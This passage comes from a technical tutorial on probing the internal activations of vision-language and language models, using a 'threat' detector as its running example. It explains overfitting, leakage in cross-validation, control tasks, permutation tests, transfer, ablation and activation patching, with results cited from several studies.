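| All layers joined | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Difference | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

The difference probe performs far better than the others, but some of its lead may come from information that went into the label. The labelling rule compared the model's replies with and without the image, and this probe compares the model's activations in the same two conditions. The ordinary linear probe is better evidence that something in the activations with the image present correlates with mirages.

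The nonlinear network did no better than the linear probe on the pairs, which fits the researchers' view that a linear direction carries the signal. On a larger set without pairing, the nonlinear network scored 72.7% for Qwen over all questions, against 59.0% for the linear probe. But the words-only classifier reached 72.8% on the same set, so the nonlinear network may simply have learned to use the wording.

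Ben-Levi and colleagues state that the linear probe beat the words-only classifier for every model, set of questions and recording site when they trained on pairs. But in their results for Ovis on one set of medical questions, the linear probe on the outputs of the MLP blocks scored 63.3%, below the words-only classifier's 66.7%. That set had only 18 paired examples, too few to show which was better.

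No probe detected a signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This is unsurprising because both members of a pair have the same image, so their encoder activations are identical and a probe cannot learn to tell them apart. Threat pairs that differ only in their captions would give the same null result in the encoder, even if the encoder represented threat well.

### Why training accuracy means nothing

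Joining the activations from all layers lowered the probe's accuracy, even though the joined input included everything the single-layer probes had. A probe with more weights and the same few training examples can more easily fit patterns that occur in them by chance, and with enough activations per example, a linear probe can fit any labels.

With 200 images and a layer of 512 activations, a probe that fits the labels perfectly needs a w for which w·h is +1 for every threat and −1 for every safe scene. That makes 200 equations with 512 unknown weights. As long as no image's vector is a weighted sum of the others, the equations always have a solution, whatever the labels. The probe would therefore score 100% on its training images even if a coin toss had decided each label.

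Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 makes this exact. N points allow 2ᴺ ways of assigning two labels. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, then Cover and Efron give the number of those labellings that a linear boundary can produce as exactly C(N, d), where d is the number of dimensions. For a boundary through the origin,

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d−1)]

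where each "choose" term counts the ways of picking that many items from N−1. When N is no larger than d, the sum covers every possible term and comes to 2ᴺ, so all labellings are separable. This is the case for 200 images in 512 dimensions. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* shows how the freedom runs out as images are added. At 1,024 images, twice the number of dimensions, a linear boundary can produce half of all labellings. At 1,200 images the share is below one in a million.

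Real activations are not perfectly in general position. For instance, no probe can separate two identical images with opposite labels. But when a training set has fewer images than the layer has activations, we should expect a weakly regularised probe to reach perfect training accuracy, so only accuracy on images outside the training set is a useful measure of the probe.

A linear probe can score well even on held-out data without the network having learned the property, if the property varies smoothly with the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depended on two underlying numbers and fed them to networks of different widths. Once a network had about 100 output activations, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly on new points, whether or not the network had been trained. The networks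 differed when the activations were predicted from the two numbers instead. At a width of 1,024, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations and 99% in the network trained with a strong penalty on its weights. A property can therefore be linearly decodable without being a main axis of the representation. The result does not mean that a random network would yield a good threat probe, because threat in a photograph is much harder to recover than two numbers that are plainly visible in a simulation.

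### Keeping the test scenes out of the training

In cross-validation, a researcher divides the examples into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. The score is trustworthy only if the test fold has no influence on training.

Standardising is an easy place to slip. Activations differ widely in scale, and the penalty on large weights falls hardest on activations with a small range, since those need large weights to have any effect. Researchers therefore rescale each activation:

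h′ = (h − mean) / standard deviation

The researcher should compute the mean and standard deviation from the training folds alone, then apply them to the test fold. Theodoridis and colleagues did this separately for every layer. Using all the images for this step usually does little harm, because it involves no labels. Picking the 50 activations that correlate best with the threat ratings across all the images is far worse, because the test labels then affect which activations the probe is given.

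The choice of layer and penalty needs the same care. In nested cross-validation, the researcher sets aside an outer test fold and runs a second cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the layer and penalty. The researcher then refits the probe with those settings on all the remaining data, and only then tests it on the outer fold. With 28 layers, four penalties and five folds at both levels, this takes 28 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 2,800 inner fits and five final ones, which require little compute for linear probes. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the final score measures the performance of the whole procedure rather than that of a single layer.

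Skipping the inner round inflates the result. If the activations carried no information about threat, a probe at any one layer would score 50% on average on a test set of 100 images, half of each class, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of 30 layers would average about 60%, and the best of 1,000 attention heads about 66%. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller.

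Published results often contain this bias. Ben-Levi and colleagues report the best held-out accuracy over all attention heads and layers. For logistic regression on Qwen's paired radiology questions, that accuracy was 81%, against 72% in the residual stream, and the selection may explain part of the gap. Biscione and colleagues show only the layer with the largest effect in their main text, although they note that the results often varied considerably between layers. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting every layer. In most of their tasks, they also used separate sets of simulated towns for training, choosing the learning rate and testing.

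### Two frames on both sides of the split

Training and testing on separate towns is a form of grouped folds, which keep related examples on the same side of the split. A group might also be the frames of one clip, the crops of one photograph, or the edited versions of one scene.

Suppose a researcher has 100 video clips, 50 threatening and 50 safe, and takes two frames from each. The probed layer has 100 activations. Each activation is 1 for both frames of a single clip, perhaps because of that clip's particular street and lighting, and 0 for all other frames. Nothing in these activations groups the threatening clips together.

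The researcher shuffles the 200 frames and makes five folds of 40. For any test frame, 160 of the other 199 frames are in the training set, so the chance that its twin is among them is 160/199, or about 0.80. During training, the probe gives a positive weight to the activation for each threatening clip it meets and a negative weight to the activation for each safe one. A test frame with its twin in the training set therefore gets the right label every time. For the remaining 20% of test frames, the relevant weight is still zero and the probe can only guess. The expected accuracy is about

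0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

Grouped folds put both frames of a clip in the training set or both in the test set. Each test frame then activates a weight that training never updated. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to about 0.5 because the higher score came entirely from recognising clips.

Extracting more frames per clip makes this worse, because a test frame then almost always has another frame from the same clip in the training set. It also makes the dataset look larger than it is, since a hundred clips provide only a hundred independent examples however many frames the researcher extracts. The error bars should reflect the number of clips.

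### What a report should state

Belinkov points out that a probing score depends on the original model, the data behind that model, the probe and the probing data. Someone who wants to repeat a threat probe on a vision-language model needs at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, the image size and the full prompt, including any instruction before the image
- the layer and tokens behind each vector, whether the recording came before or after the question, and any averaging
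- the source of the labels and the number of independent scenes or clips in each class
- the type of probe, its penalty, the standardisation and every setting tried
- the rule for grouping examples into folds, and the data used to choose the layer and penalty
- the held-out score at every layer tried, with the chance level and the spread across splits

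## Checking that the probe reads the category and not a correlate

A threat probe that scores well on held-out images may only be recognising snakes. Choosing examples carefully removes some of these shortcuts, but nobody can balance a set of images for every correlate, so researchers also need checks they can run on a finished probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words by part of speech finds that information in the activations or learns the task by itself. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word could memorise a tag for it.

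To measure how far memorising could take a probe, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, chosen from the 45 real ones, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

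selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one is far better at memorising. It also often tagged singular names, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. This may be because it combined two separate clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word was a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

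Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on word identity. Similarly, the layer with the best threat score might just be the layer where animals are easiest to recognise.

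### Shuffling at the right level

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that how to extend them to other properties is less clear. Images have no vocabulary, so the researcher has to decide which images share a random label. That decision determines which shortcut the control can detect.

In a made-up example, a set contains 1,000 pictures of 40 kinds of animal, half of them threatening, and pictures of every kind appear in both the training and test folds.

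| Labels | Balanced accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat labels | 0.86 | |
| Shuffled per image | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Shuffled per animal type | 0.84 | 0.02 |

In the per-image control, each picture gets its own random label. No probe can predict that label for a picture it has never seen, so the score stays near 0.5 however powerful the probe is, and the selectivity of 0.35 is just the threat score minus chance. In the per-type control, all pictures of one type of animal, such as cobras, share a random label. Only this control shows that the probe recognises types of animal well enough to account for nearly all of the threat score.

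Whether animal recognition produced the 0.86 depends on how often each animal is threatening in the set. If half the pictures of each animal were threatening, an animal detector would score 0.5 on the real labels, so the probe would have to be using something else, even though the per-type control could still reach 0.84. In a second control, the researcher shuffles the real labels among pictures of the same animal, so that each animal keeps its share of threats. A probe can then beat chance only by recognising the animal and predicting its usual label.

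The level at which to assign random labels is easy to get wrong because short descriptions of the method leave it out. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which a reader could take to mean one label per image.

The same mistake can hide a leak between training and test data. In the earlier example of 100 video clips with two frames each, a probe scored 0.90 by recognising clips. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would lower the score to about 0.5 and make the original result look sound. Shuffling them clip by clip, so that both frames still share a label, would leave the score at 0.90 and expose the leak.

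Low accuracy on a per-type control is uninformative about the probe if the folds separate the kinds of animal. A probe can't learn the random label of an animal that is missing from its training data, so control accuracy falls to chance automatically. The score on the real labels then measures transfer to new animals.

### Two controls for one correlate

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) used both a fixed random label per group and a shuffle of labels within groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the hidden state of one token from the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They copied it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes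 to predict this label from the state alone on 25 tasks, keeping all states from one question in the same fold.

States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out how far along the reasoning a token was. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe, with the same folds and penalties as the real ones:

- The origin control gave all states at one position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the position.
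- The within-position control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe could succeed only by predicting each position's success rate.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks, at one late layer of each model.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

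The probes could identify positions to some extent, but success rates by position explain little of the real score. The averages obscure one failure on a task about judging causes, where the probe for Qwen reached only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

These controls rule out position but not every other correlate. Shuffling labels within a position also randomises which questions have recovering states, so a probe that only detected easy questions would also do worse after the shuffle. The gap between 0.836 and 0.552 could therefore partly reflect question difficulty. Shuffling labels within each question would test that.

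For a threat probe, the correlate can be animal type instead of position. In video, it could be the time since the start of the clip, if danger tends to come late.

### Permutation tests

Permutation tests use the same kind of shuffling to find out how often a score as high as the real one would arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure and records the score, and does this many times. If k of N shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

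p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Suppose that none of 999 per-image shuffles in the animal example reaches 0.86, but 200 of 999 per-type shuffles do. The per-image test gives p = 0.001, so the threat labels are clearly related to the activations. The per-type test gives p = 201/1,000, or about 0.20, so 0.86 is an unremarkable score for a probe that just recognises animals. Only the per-type test checks whether the probe reads more than the animal.

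Each run with shuffled labels has to repeat every choice the researcher made using the labels, including the choice of layer, so that the shuffled scores are inflated in the same way as the real score.

A per-type test also needs enough types. With ten kinds of animal, five of them threatening, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "threat" and "safe" throughout gives the same accuracy, so p cannot fall below 2/252, or about 0.008. With four kinds, two of them threatening, the minimum is 2/6, so no result could be significant, even with thousands of pictures.

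### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction on which control tasks rest. They hold that the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations R carry about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new data, also in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, which is why Pimentel and colleagues prefer complex probes. On this view, there is no difference between activations that encode a property and a probe that learns it. They also ask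 why a good method should penalise memorising, since people memorise much of their language.

Their argument implies that the activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, an awkward consequence that they accept. This follows because no layer can add information, and a network that gives every input different activations loses none. By the same reasoning, the activations for an image would contain exactly as much information about threat as its pixels do.

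Pimentel and colleagues propose a different control, which simplifies the activations and keeps the labels the same. In one version, they replaced the activations of the language model BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context added only 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in five of eleven languages.

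In theory BERT could not have done worse, because its activations also identify the word. The other six results came from imperfect probes and limited data, and Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, base their reply on such imperfections. They write the loss of a real probe as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + shortfall

The shortfall measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe with a small shortfall, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction applies to probes that people can train in practice.

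Zhu and Rudzicz also derive that random labels and randomised activations are nearly equivalent as controls, but their experiments support this less well than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria based on these two controls was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this agreement high because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other loss, correlated about as weakly. The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds for labels shuffled per example, but if each word has a fixed random label, a probe can predict that label from activations that identify the word.

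Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that this assumption fails in practice. They compared three methods on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. One of the three, which they introduced, trains vectors placed before the input until GPT-2 itself outputs the right tag.

| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
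|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, since it was between 13 and 67 points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one. Prompting seems to learn very little on its own, because on the untrained network it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). Yet it had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, so ranking the methods by selectivity alone would make it the least trustworthy.

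This is a serious objection to using selectivity to grade the probe alone. It matters less in the animal example, where the researcher wants to know whether this probe can identify animals from this layer, which the per-type control measures. Hewitt and Liang treat a probing score as the joint product of the probe and the activations. But the result makes it risky to compare selectivity between networks, because a model with lower selectivity for threat may represent threat just as well as another model and represent animals better.

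### Untrained networks and simple baselines

Testing a probe on an untrained copy of a network shows how much the architecture and the probe can achieve without anything the network learned. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the 97.2% and 96.6% for the trained layers. Selectivity was lower, at 20.6, which suggests that this probe relied more on word identity.

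Comparing trained and untrained networks matters most when the probe is complex. Barez and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen model of how it computes. For threat, though, a large gap between trained and untrained networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary training teaches an image model to recognise animals, which would also improve a snake detector.

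Simple baselines test for particular shortcuts. A researcher can train one classifier on each image's average brightness, colours and sharpness, or on a tiny thumbnail, and another on a list of the objects in the image, without their positions or actions. The object-list classifier resembles the words-only classifier that Ben-Levi and colleagues used for mirages.

If the object list scores as well as the probe, the activations have not been shown to add anything. Even when the probe scores higher, it may mostly follow the objects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier on the object list is right about 800 of 1,000 images and the probe is right about 860. Two very different patterns fit these totals:

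| Images | Probe right, pattern 1 | Probe right, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that the object list gets right | 800 | 700 |
| 200 that the object list gets wrong | 60 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 860 | 860 |

In pattern 1, the probe is right on only 30% of the images that the object list gets wrong. That is worse than guessing, so the probe shares most of the object list's mistakes. In pattern 2, the probe is right on 80% of those images and must be using other information. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should report the score on the images that the baseline gets wrong.

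Belinkov also describes comparisons with an upper limit, such as human performance or a model trained directly on the task. A threat score of 0.86 would be close to the upper limit if two people labelling the same images agreed on 88% of them.

### How easily the probe can learn the label

Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may reveal how easily the rest of a network could use the information, and call for a rigorous measure of this. Voita and Titov proposed one candidate, description-length probing, in 2020. Belinkov explains that this method measures the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so it accounts for both the probe's accuracy and its complexity.

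One way to compute the length is to send the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label, because the receiver can only guess. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. A label costs −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. At p = 0.5 the cost is 1 bit, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.15 bits. Here is an invented example with two layers:

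| Images sent | Images used for training | Layer X, bits per label | Layer Y, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total for 800 labels | | 360 bits | 450 bits |

The probes on both layers reach the same final loss, but the probe on layer X needs fewer examples to reach it, so threat is easier to extract from layer X. A probe that has to memorise many unrelated cases would need more examples and produce a longer code. Hewitt and Liang found something similar for parts of speech, where training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy on the control task more than on the real one.

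However, a short code doesn't show that the probe reads threat. If all the threats in the dataset are snakes, "snake" may be the shortest description of the labels. Description length is useful for comparing layers or probes once other checks have accounted for the correlates.

### Transfer to new objects, scenes and sources

All of these checks use examples from one collection, so they can miss a correlate that runs through the whole collection. In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe on some kinds of data, fixes its weights and applies it to another kind. The new data could contain a different animal, a street instead of a forest, or photographs from another source. Changing one of these at a time makes a failure easier to explain.

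Several studies from 2026 tested transfer in language models, and all found losses, though of very different sizes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out one dataset at a time to test probes that read intent from text. The best probe's mean AUROC fell from 0.998 on familiar datasets to 0.918 on the held-out ones. Accuracy varied far more between held-out datasets (standard deviation 0.25 to 0.30) than between ordinary folds (about 0.01). The paper attributes this to the probes having learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the training datasets. Ordinary cross-validation could not have revealed the problem, because the same surface features appeared in every fold.

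A probe can also fail to transfer because the right cut-off differs between datasets. *Latent Undertow* reports that a nonlinear probe's mean AUROC was 0.844 when calculated separately for each held-out dataset, but 0.747 when calculated on the pooled scores. The probe often ranked examples correctly within a dataset, but a high score in one dataset could be ordinary in another.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested transfer between their 25 tasks, which gives 600 pairs of a training task and a different test task. In both models, 587 of the pairs scored above chance. But the mean AUROC was much lower across tasks than within a task, at 0.66 against 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.63 against 0.80 for Qwen. Position accounted for almost none of the transfer, since the within-position control probes reached only 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks.

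Probes transferred somewhat better between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two arithmetic tasks, than between tasks of different types (0.71 against 0.65 for LLaMA). The 600 scores are not independent, because each task appears in many pairs, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than among the scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

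A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information it was trained to read. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes separated correct from incorrect answers less well when their training data left out the test dataset, and they largely failed to separate them when trained on a different kind of task. But new linear probes, trained and tested within each dataset, still performed well, so the information was still present but encoded differently. If a threat probe fails on new photographs, as Zhou's near/far probe did, researchers should train a second probe on those photographs before concluding anything about the model.

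The size of the change also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Gemini models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, where the subject can stay the same while the form changes. A comparable change for images might be from single photographs to long videos. None of these studies tested threat in images, so they show which failures to look for but not how large they would be.

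### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high when labels are shuffled per animal type | The probe can identify the animals | Shuffle real labels within each animal; add safe and threatening pictures of each |
| Score stays above chance when labels are shuffled per image | Test labels influenced the choice of layer or activations | Move every such choice inside the training folds |
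| Score stays high when labels are shuffled per clip | Frames from one clip are on both sides of the split | Use grouped folds |
| Untrained network scores almost as well | The label follows simple visual features, or the probe is too powerful | Train a classifier on brightness and colour; try a linear probe |
| Object list scores almost as well | The probe may follow the objects | Score the probe only on images that the object list gets wrong |
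| Nonlinear probe succeeds and linear probe fails | The label is hard to extract, or the probe memorises | Run the control task with both probes; compare description lengths |
| Score collapses on one new kind of threat | The probe combines separate detectors | Hold out each kind of threat in turn |
| AUROC holds on a new source but balanced accuracy falls | The cut-off has shifted | Report both measures for each source; reset the cut-off on separate examples |
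| Old probe fails on a new source but a new probe works | The activations relate to the label differently there | Train on several sources and test on another |
| Old and new probes both fail on a new source | The information is missing there or hard to extract | Try other layers and tokens, and more labelled examples |

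## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers test whether a model uses what a threat probe reads by changing the model's activations during a run. They can remove information from the activations (ablation), replace them with activations from a run on another input (patching) or shift them in a chosen direction (steering).

### How a network comes to carry unused information

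*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a property was the same in every training example. The networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A probe read tense with 82.8% accuracy from a network whose training examples all had main verbs in the past tense, and with 82.9% accuracy from a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

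Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to 63% and 64%, still above the 50% expected by chance. A vision-language model usually starts from a vision encoder trained for another purpose, so threat information that a probe reads from the encoder may likewise be left over from that earlier training.

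Networks can even retain noise. In another of their experiments, the task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Probes did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain more irrelevant information.

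Current language models show a similar gap between activations and answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six of them whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Linear probes read the truth of these negated statements almost perfectly from every model, but several models answered poorly until their developers had trained them further as assistants. The probes did well before and after that training, so their scores did not show whether the models' answers reflected the information.

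### Removing a direction

The simplest ablation removes the direction that a linear probe has found:

1. Fit the probe on training scenes and divide its weights w by their length, which gives a unit vector v.
2. Run the model on other scenes. At the probed layer, replace each activation vector h with h′ = h − (h·v)v.
3. Let the later layers compute from h′ as usual, and compare the answers with those from a normal run.

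The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that component from h. The probe worked by hand earlier had weights (2, −1) and b = −1, so v = (2, −1)/√5. For a scene with activations (2, 1), the formula subtracts (1.2, −0.6) and leaves (0.8, 1.6). The probe's sum w·h′ + b is then −1 for this and every other scene, so this probe can no longer separate threats from safe scenes.

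The model's danger judgements may get worse for reasons other than the loss of threat information. Deleting any part of the activations can do damage, so the researcher should also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. The ablation may also leave the model unable to recognise a snake, which would make it judge snake scenes badly, so the researcher should check that it still names objects and answers unrelated questions. As when scoring a probe, the researcher should test on held-out scenes and keep related scenes in the same split.

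### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned ablation into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They used iterative nullspace projection, which involves fitting a linear probe, projecting out the directions it used, and repeating this on what is left until no new probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied it to the vectors that the language model BERT uses to predict words. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

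| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
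| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to what BERT used. The probe for phrase starts beat the most-common-label baseline by 26 points, but removing that information did no harm. The probe for names beat its baseline by only 7 points, yet removing the information about names lowered word accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and importance were essentially uncorrelated, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

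The results in the table need to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing grammatical role took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The result for grammatical role is therefore much weaker evidence of use than the result for the 12 parts of speech.

Removing a property can also remove information correlated with it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the last step of the model. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached 74%. The test is somewhat lenient, because the same extra labels and training also improved the intact model by 3 to 4 points.

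The finding that removing phrase boundaries does no harm comes from one place in the model and one task. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. They also suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Similarly, if ablating threat at a late layer has no effect, the model may have used the threat information earlier.

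### Why removing one direction does not test necessity

Many studies skip the repetition and remove only the probe's own direction. They conclude that the model needed the information if accuracy drops sharply, and that it didn't if accuracy barely changes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually remains in the activations.

Jiang gives a two-number example. Suppose a layer stores the label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the later layers use the first copy, the model's answers get much worse, and if they use the second, its answers don't change. Neither result shows how the model would do without y.

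The remedy is to fit a new probe to the ablated activations. Jiang did this with small transformers and other sequence models on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. There were 15 combinations of task and model, each trained four times. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For one transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation.

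Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and measured the damage as a share of each model's accuracy above chance:

relative drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, repeatedly removing directions lowered performance by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations, while removing as many random directions lowered it by at most 4%. Removing only one direction lowered it by at most 4.9%, which many researchers would have taken to mean that the models did not use what the probe read. The difference between single and repeated removal may be smaller, because an appendix also gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the models on the odd-or-even task.

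On the bracket task, Jiang reached the limit of 100 removed directions in layers with only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison is more informative at 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced performance by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

Larger networks hold more copies of the information a probe reads. In two pretrained language models with 768 activations per layer, removing up to 256 directions reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 71% and 89% on average, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions. But new probes still reached accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64, where chance is 0.50, so the removal was incomplete. The results also varied widely between training runs. Current vision-language models have even wider layers and hold copies at many tokens, so a researcher testing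 a threat probe may never get a new probe's accuracy down to chance. In that case, the researcher should report the new probe's accuracy alongside the change in the model's answers.

In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions from a small model. A new probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model still solved the task. This is good evidence that the model was not using the information for the task, though the information might survive in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot read.

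Jiang compared removing each probe's direction with removing random directions along which the activations vary about as much, and removing the random ones did almost no damage. A large drop in performance therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the probe's particular direction, though not that it needs every copy of the information. The layer where removing the direction does the most damage can also differ from the layer where the probe does best. In one 12-layer model on the bracket task, the probe did best at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

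### Copying a state from another input

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a threatening and a safe version of a scene. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations from the safe run, then runs the threatening version again with the vector at one layer and one token replaced by the corresponding saved vector. If the answer moves towards "safe", the vector at that layer and token can influence the answer.

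In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) used patching to study safety judgements in three vision-language models. They built SSU-Bench, a set of matched pairs in which a harmless image and a harmless question become unsafe only in combination. In 57 pairs, one word of the question changes. For example, with a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In the other 60 pairs, the question stays the same and part of the image changes, such as a traffic signal. The models had to answer Yes for safe or No for unsafe.

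The researchers patched the changed word, the image tokens over the edited region or the last token of the input, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with

recovery = (P(patched) − P(unsafe)) / (P(safe) − P(unsafe))

where P is the model's probability of answering "safe". If P is 0.9 for the safe version, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.7 after patching, recovery is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

Patching the changed word or image region worked in early layers and lost its effect with depth. Patching the last token did almost nothing at first, then became effective within a few layers. The table shows the first layer (counting from 0) where mean recovery at the last token passed 0.5.

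| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Word changed: pairs used | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| Word changed: first layer above 0.5 | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Word changed: recovery one layer earlier, then at that layer | 0.426, 0.694 | 0.350, 0.617 | 0.496, 0.813 |
| Image changed: pairs used | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Image changed: first layer above 0.5 | 44 | 18 | 26 |
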